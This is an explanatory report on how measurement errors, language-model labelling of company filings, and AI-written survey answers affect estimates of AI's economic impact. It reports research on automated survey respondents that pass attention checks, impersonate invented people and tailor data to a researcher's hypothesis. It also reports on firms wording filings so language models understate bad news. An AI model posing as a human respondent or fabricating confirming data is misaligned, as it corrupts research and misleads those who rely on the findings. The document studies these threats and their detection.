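Statisticians measure real output by dividing spending by a price index. If sales rise by 5 percent and prices by 3 percent, output has grown by about 2 percent. If the index understates inflation at 2 percent, output appears to grow by about 3 percent, and measured productivity growth is also a percentage point too high. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, whose national accounts supply most of the output data, uses detailed consumer price indexes to adjust much of household spending for inflation.

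BLS staff traditionally collect prices by following selected products in shops and on websites. Some companies now send BLS their sales data instead. Konny, Williams and Friedman (2022), in *Big Data in the US Consumer Price Index*, explain that these files can contain hundreds of thousands of products, sorted into the company's own categories. BLS has to match each product to a CPI category before it can use the price.

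The inventory lists the classifier for this work as deployed, but its documented use is limited to one department store. BLS has used it for that store since March 2019, according to Williams and Whitford (2024) in *Machine Learning Classification of Product Categories in Scanner Data*. The classifier counts the words in a product's description, ignoring their order, and uses logistic regression to choose the most likely category. BLS adapted it from software that codes workplace injuries.

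In tests, the classifier's F1 score was 0.99 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a category's products that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that category that are correct. Most categories had no errors, and the mistakes included putting women's tops among men's shirts. On groceries, which were harder to classify, the same simple method scored 0.89 and a neural network scored 0.97, with mistakes such as confusing fresh with processed seafood. The grocery work was still research in October 2024.

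Misclassifying a product doesn't distort price indexes if prices in both categories change at the same rate. Suppose instead that women's tops get 2 percent cheaper, men's shirts get 4 percent more expensive, and people spend equally on each. The average price rises by 1 percent. If 5 percent of the tops, by value, are counted in the index for shirts, that index rises by 3.71 percent instead of 4, and the average rises by 0.86 percent instead of 1. Real output of this clothing then appears to grow 0.14 percentage points faster than it really does. If such clothing made up 2 percent of all output, measured total growth would be about 0.003 points too high. If equal amounts of clothing were misclassified in each direction, total growth wouldn't be affected.

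The actual effect should be smaller still, since the test errors were rarer and only one store is involved. Neither the inventory nor Williams and Whitford give the store's weight in the CPI, so outsiders can't calculate the effect exactly. Clothing poses a more serious problem because a garment usually starts at full price and ends on clearance. Konny and colleagues warn that this pattern makes some price indexes built from sales data drift downward, even if every product is in the right category.

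BLS also uses machine learning in other parts of its price statistics. The CPI's weights come largely from a survey of household spending, and the inventory lists tools that classify purchases in that survey and estimate missing amounts. Another tool uses past trends to recommend a normal range for a producer price. If AI made a service suddenly much cheaper, the true price could fall outside that range. The tool only helps detect outliers, so the harm would depend on whether staff rejected the correct price.

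Finally, price changes for AI products are hard to measure even when the products are classified perfectly. If a chatbot subscription costs the same as last year but the chatbot has improved, its quality-adjusted price has fallen. A price index that misses the improvement will understate how much households get for their money.

### How the errors compare with AI's effect

Yotzov and colleagues also asked the executives in their survey how AI had affected productivity at their firms. About 89 percent reported no effect over the past three years. The average gain was 0.29 percent over the whole period, or about 0.1 percent a year. For the next three years, executives expected a gain of 1.4 percent on average, and 2.3 percent in the United States.

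The 0.29 percent is approximate because executives chose from five broad answers, and the researchers counted every gain below 5 percent as 2.5 percent. They also defined productivity as sales volume per employee. If AI lets staff do the same work in fewer hours, output per hour rises but sales per employee stay the same.

Another survey found larger gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 finance chiefs and other executives about AI's effects in 2025. When asked directly, the executives put the average gain in labour productivity at 1.8 percent. The researchers also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue implied a gain of only 0.6 percent.

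The researchers think the gap probably reflects improvements that haven't yet brought in revenue. The executives' forecasts implied a gain of 1.8 percent in 2026, which would fit that explanation if it came about. The executives may also overrate AI, as the developers in METR's first trial did. In addition, the revenue figures aren't adjusted for prices. A company that uses AI to do more work and charges less for it could show no gain in revenue per worker, even though its real output had risen.

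The table compares these estimates with the errors described above and with the effect of missing data, as changes in the level of productivity.

| | Change in productivity level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect over three years | +0.29% | Executives in four countries |
| AI's implied effect in 2025 | +0.6% | US finance chiefs |
| Off-the-clock ratio wrongly stays at 1.03 | −1.9% | Illustration |
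| Model puts salaried share 2 points too high | −0.15% | Illustration |
| Clothing in the wrong price index | +0.003% | Illustration |
| Alternative leave ratio, spring 2020 | +1.1% | BLS researchers' growth rates |
| October 2025 ratio wrong by 0.3% | 0.1% either way | Illustration |

The row for October 2025 reflects the government shutdown, which stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) from collecting the household survey that month. According to the bureau's *Productivity program treatment of missing October 2025 source data*, staff estimated October from September and November and used the result in the off-the-clock adjustment. October is a third of the quarter, so an error of 0.3 percent in that month's adjustment ratio would become 0.1 percent for the quarter. BLS reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, which multiplies the error by about four, so growth would be wrong by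 about 0.4 percentage points. That is several times AI's yearly effect as Yotzov and colleagues measured it.

The employer survey also has gaps. BLS said in 2022 that only about 30 percent of sampled establishments reported hours for all their employees. The hours figures are therefore open to the same nonresponse bias as the BTOS, even if no AI model is used to produce them.

Whether such errors can hide AI's effect depends on its size, and forecasts vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. They also cite Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, who estimate that generative AI could add 1.5 points a year to labour productivity growth. Baslandze and colleagues cite Aghion and Bunel, whose estimates for total factor productivity run from 0.07 to 1.24 points a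 year. The first two forecasts differ partly because labour productivity also grows when workers have more equipment, but they would still be more than ten times apart after adjusting for that.

An effect of 0.07 percentage points a year would be impossible to detect in the official figures, but an effect of 1.5 points would be hard to miss for long, because an error can hide a steady gain only if it keeps growing. The off-the-clock ratio was only 1.037 at the end of 2021. Even if all unpaid overtime ended and BLS never accounted for the change, BLS would overstate employees' hours by less than 4 percent in total, which would hide a gain of 1.5 points a year for between two and three years. It would still be hard to separate AI's effect from other causes of faster growth.

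Unmeasured investment could distort the figures for longer. Finance chiefs at large firms expected to put 55 percent of their 2026 AI spending into subscriptions, services and training, and 31 percent into developing their own systems. National accounts treat software that a firm writes for itself as investment, and therefore as output, but not the time staff spend learning to use AI or reorganizing their work around it, although the benefits may last for years.

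Suppose that 1 percent of working hours go to such learning and reorganization one year and 1.5 percent the next. Those hours still count as hours worked, but what they produce doesn't count as output, so measured productivity growth is about half a percentage point too low. When people finish reorganizing and return to their usual work, measured growth will be too high by a similar amount. A productivity boom at that point would partly reflect work done years earlier.

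## Company reports and AI inventories read by language models

Researchers need a measure of AI use at each company to find out whether companies that use AI do better than those that don't, because national productivity figures can't show this. Large US companies describe their AI use in the annual reports (Form 10-K) they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-5-mini to score each firm's AI adoption from 1 to 5 for every year from 2016 to 2025, based on passages from these reports. In the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, the share of firms scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5 percent in 2022 to 21 percent in 2025.

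### How GPT-5-mini scores a company

A 10-K can run to nearly a million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), with only a few paragraphs about AI. The researchers therefore first extract every paragraph that contains a term from a list of about 50. Most of the relevant paragraphs contain "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or their abbreviations. The list also includes "transformer", which usually means a piece of equipment in an electric utility's report, but leaves out "large language model" and "copilot". False matches do little harm because GPT-5-mini can still disregard them, but a relevant paragraph with none of the listed terms never reaches the model.

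GPT-5-mini then receives the paragraphs and a rubric, and returns a single number.

| Score | What the rubric requires | Example from a 2024 report | Firms in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No evidence of current use | Everest: AI may bring costly regulation | 18% |
| 2 | Exploring AI or preparing for it | Best Buy: AI training for shop staff | 15% |
| 3 | AI in specific products or processes | Fiserv: AI in customer service and fraud control | 45% |
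| 4 | Production use, with expected financial results | FedEx: AI creates chances to improve efficiency | 10% |
| 5 | AI central to strategy and financial performance | Meta: AI ranks posts and helps advertisers | 11% |

The adoption rate depends heavily on which scores count as adoption. Yu and colleagues call a score of 3 the "pilot phase", but Fiserv reports that it already uses AI in customer service and fraud control. If firms with a 3 counted as adopters, the rate for 2025 would be 67 percent instead of 21. The distinction between a 3 and a 4 is also unclear. The FedEx passage mentions efficiency and tests of driverless technology but no expected savings or revenue, so a strict reader might have given it a 3.

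The researchers checked scores by hand and found them largely in line with expectations, but they report no accuracy rate against human labels. Their main validation uses industry averages, which correlated at 0.76 with BTOS adoption rates for 2023–24 and at 0.87 with the share of businesses paying for AI in 2025 according to Ramp, a corporate card provider.

These correlations show that the scores rank industries sensibly, but not whether the scores distinguish adopters from non-adopters within an industry or identify the year a firm adopted AI. Some year-to-year changes are hard to believe. Visa scored 4 in 2020, 1 in each of the next two years and 5 in 2024, although it has long used AI to detect fraud. PayPal's score fell from 3 to 1 in 2023 and returned to 3 a year later.

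Apple and Netflix score 1 in every year, which means no evidence of any current AI use. Yu and colleagues take Apple's low score as a sign that the method works, because many observers think Apple lags behind its rivals in AI. But Apple has sold phones with AI features since 2024, and Netflix has used machine learning to recommend films for far longer. GPT-5-mini may have read both companies' reports correctly and still misjudged their AI use.

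### An audit of 1,000 passages

*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) used a smaller language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a similar set of filings and did measure the model's errors. The model labelled 26,279 passages about AI from 2017 to 2025 according to whether the company said it was already using AI. It classified each passage three times, and a passage counted only if at least two runs agreed and pointed to overlapping evidence.

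Karasan compared the model's labels with human labels for 1,000 passages. The model's specificity was 97.3 percent, but its sensitivity was 56.6 percent, so it missed almost half of the passages that reported current use. By its labels, 11.6 percent of passages reported current use, and correcting for its errors raised the share to 16.5 percent.

The human labels weren't fully independent of AI. A person labelled the first 200 passages without seeing the model's answers, but an AI-assisted review then changed annotations in 68 of them. Karasan also used all 1,000 labels to improve the model's instructions, so the model would probably do worse on new passages.

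The audit still supports the finding that mentions of AI grew faster than reports of its current use. Between 2017–22 and 2023–25, passages about AI became 6.3 times as common per filing, but passages reporting current use became only 3.3 times as common, so the share of AI passages reporting current use fell from 26 to 13 percent. The model's uncorrected labels put this share too low in both periods, at 18 and 9 percent, but also showed it falling by half.

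These error rates are for single passages and don't hold for whole companies. If a company doesn't use AI but mentions it in one passage, the model, with a specificity of 97.3 percent, has a 2.7 percent chance of wrongly finding current use. If the company mentions AI in eight passages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 20 percent. The average 10-K contained about one AI passage in the earlier period and eight in the later one. A rule that counts a company as an adopter if one passage is positive would therefore find more false adopters in the later period just because companies discussed AI more. GPT-5-mini avoids this problem by scoring all of a company's paragraphs together, but a longer discussion of AI might still raise the score.

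### Classifying applications instead of companies

A single score also hides how differently one company can use AI for different jobs. PepsiCo scored 4 in 2025, for example, and one of its applications is a camera system that saves over $100,000 a year on each production line. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) gives this example and proposes classifying individual applications by whether they are new to the market or only to the organisation, whether the organisation built or bought them, what they are for, and what kind of AI they use. With three purposes and three kinds of AI, this gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 types.

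One less familiar category is "co-invention", in which an organisation finds a new use for AI that it didn't develop. KPMG may be an example. It bought an assistant that its competitors can also buy and connected it to 200,000 pages of its own records on past software projects. A survey that records only whether a firm uses AI would count this the same as a subscription for drafting emails.

Castellacci used three inventories to find a real application for each of the 36 types. The US government's inventory lists 3,611 applications that federal agencies reported for 2025, and a British register of algorithms in public bodies has 141 records. The World Economic Forum supplied 33 cases, mostly from companies. It had selected these cases for their demonstrated results, so they can't show how often AI succeeds.

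The paper gives conflicting accounts of which inventories were coded with AI. According to its methods section, Claude Opus 5 proposed codes only for the British and WEF descriptions, and Castellacci checked them case by case against the sources. The federal inventory was coded by fixed rules, using fields that the agencies had filled in. But the declaration at the end of the paper says Claude classified the applications in all three inventories. The methods section is more detailed and probably more accurate, but the discrepancy matters because the largest set of results comes from the federal inventory.

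In that inventory, 72 percent of the classified applications aimed at efficiency and 6 percent at serving the public. If rules produced these figures, the errors come from the rules. For example, the rules count everything filed under "Health and Medical" as efficiency, even an application that deals directly with patients. Only 1,140 of the 3,611 records had enough information to classify, and the rules excluded AI agents and natural language processing because neither fits a single kind of AI. The finding that 37 percent of applications used generative AI is therefore weak evidence about federal AI as a whole.

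A second coding of the WEF cases gave the same distribution as the first. This is reassuring, but individual cases could still have been coded differently.

### When the report itself is misleading

Even a language model that made no errors could only find what a company has written. Yu and colleagues chose 10-Ks partly because the law prohibits materially false statements in them, and there is evidence that they contain real information. In *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, Cao, Liu and colleagues found that companies' AI disclosures are closely related to how many AI jobs they advertise.

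Companies still have reasons to exaggerate. Yu and colleagues mention Allbirds, a shoe company whose share price rose by more than 600 percent after it announced it would become "NewBird AI". Karasan cites recent studies that compared what companies say about AI with their AI investment or hiring, and found that the two differ. A company can also give a false impression without lying, by describing one small project at length.

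Other companies disclose too little about their use of AI. Routine uses may not matter enough to investors to appear in a 10-K, and CIO Dive quotes a warning that a company could face a shareholder lawsuit if it claims cost savings of 20 percent that don't hold up. Fear of such lawsuits would particularly reduce the number of 4s, which require expected financial results. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* reports that companies whose disclosures are read more often by AI cut back on voluntary disclosure after ChatGPT appeared.

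Many companies now mention AI without reporting that they use it. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* counted 444 S&P 500 firms, about 89 percent of the index, with an AI term in their 10-K for 2024, up from 55 for 2019. In the other study, only 69 percent of firms scored 2 or more in 2024. The two studies used different lists of terms, so the 20-point gap is only a rough estimate of the share of companies that mention AI without reporting its use.

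Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms use AI, but 30 of them don't say so in their reports, and that 40 of the other 800 falsely claim to use it. A language model that read every report correctly would count 210 adopters. The resulting adoption rate of 21 percent would be close to the true 20 percent, but nearly a fifth of the firms counted wouldn't use AI. An audit like Karasan's couldn't detect this, because human annotators reading the same reports would make the same mistakes. Researchers would need outside evidence, such as purchases of AI software.

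### Reports drafted with AI

Companies increasingly use AI to write the text that researchers then analyse with AI. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that up to 24 percent of the text in corporate press releases came from language models by late 2024. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than 5 million sentences from the risk sections of 10-Ks, in which AI-generated sentences became 38 percent more common after ChatGPT's launch. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, and stylistic clues are weak evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that a "not just this, but that" phrasing associated with chatbots appeared in 208 documents from large companies in 2025, up from 49 in 2023, but people also write that way.

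According to Esade, risk sections written with more help from AI were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardised and less specific to the company. If descriptions of AI use change in the same way, GPT-5-mini could give them lower scores, because a 3 requires specific products or processes. AI drafting could also raise scores. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI lets companies write impressive claims about their technology with almost no effort, whatever they can really do. Some models also favour AI as a subject when estimating salaries, and a model that did the same when drafting reports might give AI more space.

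The evidence on quality is mixed. *More Than Human* links AI-generated language to more informative earnings releases and finds that managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors use less of it.

Apparently no one has published a test of whether AI drafting changes how often companies mention AI in their 10-Ks, or the adoption scores that a model gives them. Researchers could easily test part of this by having a chatbot rewrite the AI passages in reports from before ChatGPT, without changing the facts, and comparing the scores. Any effect would matter most for measuring the trend in adoption, because AI drafting and AI adoption have spread in the same years.

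Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft their filings so that language models are more likely to miss or understate unwelcome information. Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago has students try to get favourable responses from a model by reordering paragraphs without changing a word. Some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. The keyword filter used by Yu and colleagues gives some protection against reordering because it finds paragraphs wherever they appear in a filing, but it does not protect against careful wording.

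### How labelling errors change an estimated effect

Yu and colleagues used their scores to study company performance, mainly by comparing each firm with itself in different years. Outside the technology sector, net profit margins (profit as a share of revenue) were 2.7 percentage points lower when a firm scored 3 than when it scored 1, but 12.6 points higher when it scored 5. The researchers call this a J-curve and suggest that AI costs money before it pays off. In the technology sector, margins were about 5 points higher at a score of 5, with no dip.

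They found no gain in revenue per employee and no clear link with capital spending, and they caution that all these results are correlations. The evidence for the J-curve is not robust. By their count, only 19 firms outside technology had reached a 5, and the dip at 3 was no longer statistically significant when they compared firms only with others in the same sector and year.

Labelling errors can weaken such results or create them. Suppose that 20 percent of 1,000 firms use AI, with average margins of 15 percent, and that the others average 10 percent. A model with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent labels 176 firms as adopters, of which 160 really use AI. Among the 824 firms that it labels as non-adopters, 40 use AI. If the errors have nothing to do with performance, then

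measured gap = true gap × (share of labelled adopters using AI − share of other firms using AI)

which is 5 × (160/176 − 40/824), or 4.3 points. The measured gap is about 86 percent of the true one.

The shrinkage depends on how common AI is. If 5 percent of firms used it, the gap measured with the same model would be 67 percent of the true gap, because a third of the firms labeled as adopters would be false positives. As adoption rose from 5 to 20 percent, the measured gap would grow from 3.3 to 4.3 points, and AI's effect would seem to have grown even though only the number of users had changed. Misleading reports also shrink the measured gap. With the reports from the earlier example, in which 30 users didn't disclose their AI use and 40 non-users falsely claimed to use it, the measured gap at 20 percent adoption would again be about 67 percent of the true gap.

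Now suppose that AI has no effect on profits, but the model is more likely to label successful firms as adopters. Its sensitivity is 90 percent for successful firms and 70 percent for the rest, and its specificity is 97 percent and 99 percent, respectively.

| | Successful firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 500 | 500 |
| Average profit margin | 15% | 5% |
| Firms that use AI | 100 | 100 |
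| Users labelled as adopters | 90 | 70 |
| Non-users labelled as adopters | 12 | 4 |
| All firms labelled as adopters | 102 | 74 |

Successful firms make up 58 percent of the labelled adopters but only 48 percent of the labelled non-adopters. The average margin is therefore 10.8 percent for labelled adopters and 9.8 percent for labelled non-adopters, and AI appears to raise margins by one percentage point. A larger sample would make this false result look more certain. Over all 1,000 firms, the model's sensitivity is still 80 percent and its specificity 98 percent, as in the first example, so the usual accuracy figures do not reveal the error.

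The S&P 500 rubric is prone to this kind of error because its top two scores depend partly on what a company writes about its finances. Suppose two firms use the same AI. The one with rising profits can write that AI is driving its results and gets a 5, while the one with falling profits can't and gets a 3. High margins would then go with 5s and low margins with 3s, producing a J-curve even if AI had affected neither firm. Comparing each firm with itself over time doesn't solve the problem, since a firm may write more confidently about AI in a good year. GPT-5-mini may also have learned from its training data which companies are successful, and this could affect its scores because the prompt asks about the company's adoption, not only about the content of the passages.

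An error as small as the one in the table couldn't explain a 12.6-point difference, though errors at the top of the scale could be larger. Yu and colleagues published their keyword list, rubric and prompt, so other researchers could remove company names and statements about financial results from the passages and check whether the pattern remains.

### When the choice of model decides the result

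A researcher who uses a language model to label text has to choose a model, a prompt and various settings. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often reasonable choices lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, had 18 models produce 13 million labels, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached using human labels.

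The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 percent of hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones, which is consistent with the shrinking gap described above. The risk varied by task, from 5 percent for detecting humour to more than 65 percent for some models classifying ideology. More accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions, but high accuracy didn't remove the risk.

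The researchers use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching wrong conclusions because of such choices, whether or not anyone intends to. They found that a researcher could easily cheat by picking among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. This could have produced a statistically significant result for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect, and reversed the direction of the effect in 68.3 percent of the cases where there was one.

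Careful prompting gave little protection. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in risk that the researchers could explain. Rewording can still help a cheat, even though no style of prompt is reliably safer than another, because different prompts give different answers and someone who tries several can keep the answer they like.

The 31 percent figure shouldn't be applied directly to company reports, because the tasks were different, today's models are better, and the human labels must contain some mistakes. The test was also strict, since a result that only just crossed the threshold for statistical significance counted as a different conclusion. Near that threshold, error rates approached 70 percent.

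The 2.7-point dip in profit margins at a score of 3 has a standard error of 1.3 points. The estimate is about twice its standard error, which is roughly the minimum for statistical significance, so another model or prompt could easily make the dip disappear. The 12.6-point difference at a score of 5 is three times its standard error, so a change of model is less likely to eliminate it, but it could still result from an error that several models share.

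## Survey answers written by AI

Survey respondents, like companies, now use AI to draft text that researchers later analyse, so their answers can contain AI's mistakes before a statistical agency processes them. A worker may ask a chatbot to write or polish a reply, or let an AI agent (software that can operate a web browser) complete the whole form. A fraudster may automate accounts on a paid survey panel to collect the rewards. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers too often treat these cases as the same. A real worker's answer may still be true after AI has polished it, whereas an automated account's answers don't describe a real person.

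### Why surveys of AI use are especially vulnerable

People who answer a survey with a chatbot are AI users, so the error their answers introduce into a survey about AI depends on what the survey is meant to measure.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) shows how AI-written answers can change a survey's result. The researchers asked people how ethical it is to complete online surveys with AI. Respondents who failed the researchers' tests for AI gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The average was 2.33 on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, compared with 0.86 among people the researchers surveyed in person. Without the suspect replies, MTurk's average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference from the in-person average was not statistically significant.

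Fraud can also raise measured adoption through false "yes" answers. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who oversees the centre's survey methods, explains that people who rush through surveys for money tend to give positive answers such as "yes". They would therefore tend to say yes when asked whether they use AI at work.

Removing suspicious survey replies can make the estimated AI adoption rate too low, because some of them come from real AI users. Suppose a panel returns 1,000 replies. Real workers sent 900 of them, and 360 of those workers use AI at work, a true rate of 40 percent. Automated accounts sent the other 100, of which 90 report using AI at work.

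| Screening | Replies kept | AI users among them | Measured adoption rate of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 450 | 45% |
| Removes only the automated accounts | 900 | 360 | 40% |
| Also removes 60 real users who had a chatbot's help | 840 | 300 | 36% |

Screening lowers the rate from 45 to 36 percent, but the new figure is almost as far from the true rate as the first.

### Automated respondents and quality checks

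Survey researchers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option, to catch careless people and crude bots. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested whether such checks still work by building an automated respondent on OpenAI's o4-mini model. The respondent received an invented person's age, education, income and other traits, and kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention-check trials.

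The system's answers were also consistent with one another. For example, reported rent rose with income, and older personas were more likely to own their homes. Westwood found that the system could infer what a researcher hoped to find and produce data that confirmed it. In a study of AI and productivity, such data could show a link that doesn't exist.

The experiment shows that a coherent set of answers no longer proves that a person gave them. It doesn't show how many automated respondents are taking real surveys, and Westwood acknowledges that nobody had a precise measure. Rothschild and colleagues add that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a false account on a panel that checks identities and compares behaviour across many surveys. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, so both have a stake in the question.

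Newer tests are harder for AI agents to pass. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tried twelve tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took them in person, then kept the five that caught many agents but very few people. Only 2.4 percent of the people failed any of the five. Every fully autonomous agent designed without advance knowledge of the tests failed at least one, including those running an improved version of Westwood's instructions. The one agent whose designer knew the tests went undetected, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. A fraudster would lose money using it at present, though falling AI prices could change that.

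### How common AI answers are

The researchers then ran the five tests on seven online platforms.

| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

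These are rates of suspicious replies, and some will have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked specifically for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found much lower rates. It flagged 11 to 16 percent of replies on MTurk and at most 1 percent on any other platform. Even the flagged replies looked more like those of older bots than of language models, and careless or dishonest people were a larger problem.

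Prolific paid for that study and built its detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the results because the company hasn't released the tool. In a trial, however, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. In both studies, MTurk was by far the worst source and Prolific was among the better ones. The difference in their totals would be expected if people getting help from chatbots far outnumber agents working alone.

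In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34 percent of participants said they had used language models to answer open-ended survey questions. The share of answers written with AI should be much lower, since the 34 percent includes anyone who had ever done this. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants with the length of their submitted answers and found that about 9 percent had probably used AI or some other outside help. In the study's simulations, that much undetected cheating could shrink measured effects by 10 percent.

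Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short privacy survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8 percent of respondents on Prolific and 84 percent on MTurk for AI-assisted answers, but each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm who had used AI. They flagged nobody in another group of 50 on Prolific whom they had asked to avoid AI, though a group that small would have no cases about one time in thirteen even if the true rate were 5 percent. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, cite an earlier experiment in which up to 24 percent of workers used AI despite such a request.

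Nearly all of this evidence on chatbot help concerns written answers. People gain little by asking a chatbot which box to tick, so they should use chatbots less in surveys with mostly tick-box questions. But agents and automated accounts can tick boxes as easily as they write, and a ticked box leaves less evidence of AI use than a written answer.

### How exposed the main surveys are

Anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel, which makes fraud profitable. Kennedy gives the example of someone who runs five automated accounts and earns $30,000 a month from surveys that pay $1 each. Pew instead selects home addresses at random and contacts people by post. Its panel members take fewer than two surveys a month on average, at about $11 each, so cheating would bring in around $22 a month.

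A survey with an open link can be even more exposed to AI-written answers than a panel. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a 2025 survey that its organisers planned to advertise on social media and through professional groups. They expected about 60 replies and received 32 in three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the replies.

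The BTOS is at the safe end of this range. According to *Information for Respondents to Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, the U.S. Census Bureau chooses the businesses and sends each a login ID by letter or email, so a fraudster can't enrol large numbers of invented firms. Most of the questions also need only a tick. An employee could still give the login to an AI agent, which might guess at facts known only inside the firm. The Bureau publishes answers unedited, so its published method has no step that would correct those guesses.

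Agents could bias the BTOS even if every answer were true, because they make surveys less tedious and so might make businesses that use AI more likely to reply. If 12 percent of those businesses replied and 10 percent of other businesses did, a true adoption rate of 20 percent would appear as 23.1 percent, and adoption would seem to have grown. There is no evidence yet that this is happening, but the Bureau could check whether response rates rise faster among businesses that reported using AI in earlier rounds.

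Worker surveys are more exposed to AI-written answers. The Real-Time Population Survey, which produced the estimate that about 41 percent of workers use generative AI for their job, recruits from the Qualtrics panel of about 15 million people, who join online. Bick and colleagues report that participants receive 30 to 50 percent of the $5.50 paid for each completed survey, or roughly $1.65 to $2.75.

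To screen the replies, the researchers automatically drop anyone who finishes in less than half the typical time or won't promise to give their best answers. Qualtrics staff then remove replies that look suspicious, and the researchers read some of the written answers for signs of bots. In the online appendix to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming say that Qualtrics typically removed about 10 percent of replies in 2024, and that the researchers then removed fewer than ten of about 5,000.

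Those last few removals could mean that Qualtrics had already caught nearly all the bots, or that the remaining bots wrote too well to be noticed. The first two checks wouldn't stop a good bot, because it can make a promise and wait before clicking. The 19.6 percent failure rate on the Qualtrics panel doesn't show which explanation is right. It comes from 102 respondents, so the rate for the whole panel could easily be 13 or 28 percent, and Zhang, Walatka and colleagues didn't apply the Real-Time Population Survey's own screening.

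Bick and colleagues also compare their data with government surveys and find similar earnings, hours and industries. This similarity is good evidence against large errors, but weaker evidence against AI respondents than it used to be. Westwood's system gave its invented people traits drawn from census estimates, so a sample of them could also match official averages on many characteristics.

A better check is to ask about AI in a sample that people can't choose to join. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 38 percent of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. That is close to the worker survey's 41 percent, even though the questions and age ranges differ. If the true rate were 38 percent and automated accounts said yes 90 percent of the time, they would have to supply about 6 percent of the replies to raise the estimate to 41 percent. So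 AI respondents may have added a few points to the estimate, but they are unlikely to account for much of it.

The order of the questions has had an effect at least that large. Until August 2025, the survey first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, and only those who had were asked about using it. The researchers then asked half the sample about use first. The share who had heard of generative AI was 88.4 percent in that half and 79.6 percent in the other. Bick and colleagues adjusted their 2024 results for this, which raised reported use by 5 or 6 points. They suspect that some people had denied knowing about AI to avoid further questions. Hurried respondents seem to answer yes unless a no would shorten the survey, so their effect on the adoption rate depends on the questionnaire.

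Xu and Malkin recommend asking respondents directly whether they used AI to answer. In a survey of AI adoption, this would help separate real workers who answered with AI's help from fully automated accounts. Researchers could then publish the adoption rate with and without each group, instead of deleting both.

### Simulated respondents and filled-in answers

Some researchers deliberately use language models to produce survey answers, either by inventing whole respondents or by filling in questions that real respondents skipped or never saw. Unlike researchers whose panels have been infiltrated, they know which answers came from a model and can test them. BLS uses a random forest to fill in workers' pay status, and it learns from other respondents' answers to the same question. A language model can also answer a question that nobody in the survey was asked, because it draws on what its training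 text suggests about such people.

Simulated answers tend to be too uniform. Kennedy says that studies, including Pew's own experiments, have found that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* reports that simulated answers can vary less than human answers. Part of the reason may be that a few demographic facts reveal little about a person. *Simulating Public Opinion* argues that models also need information about people's attitudes and moral views.

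Survey answers simulated by AI can match the averages in a real survey but produce different regression coefficients, which describe how one variable changes with another. *AI Contextual Measurement for Recovering Individual and Group-Level Effects* (Jiang, Wang and Wu, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues for this problem. The results can also change with the prompt or the model.

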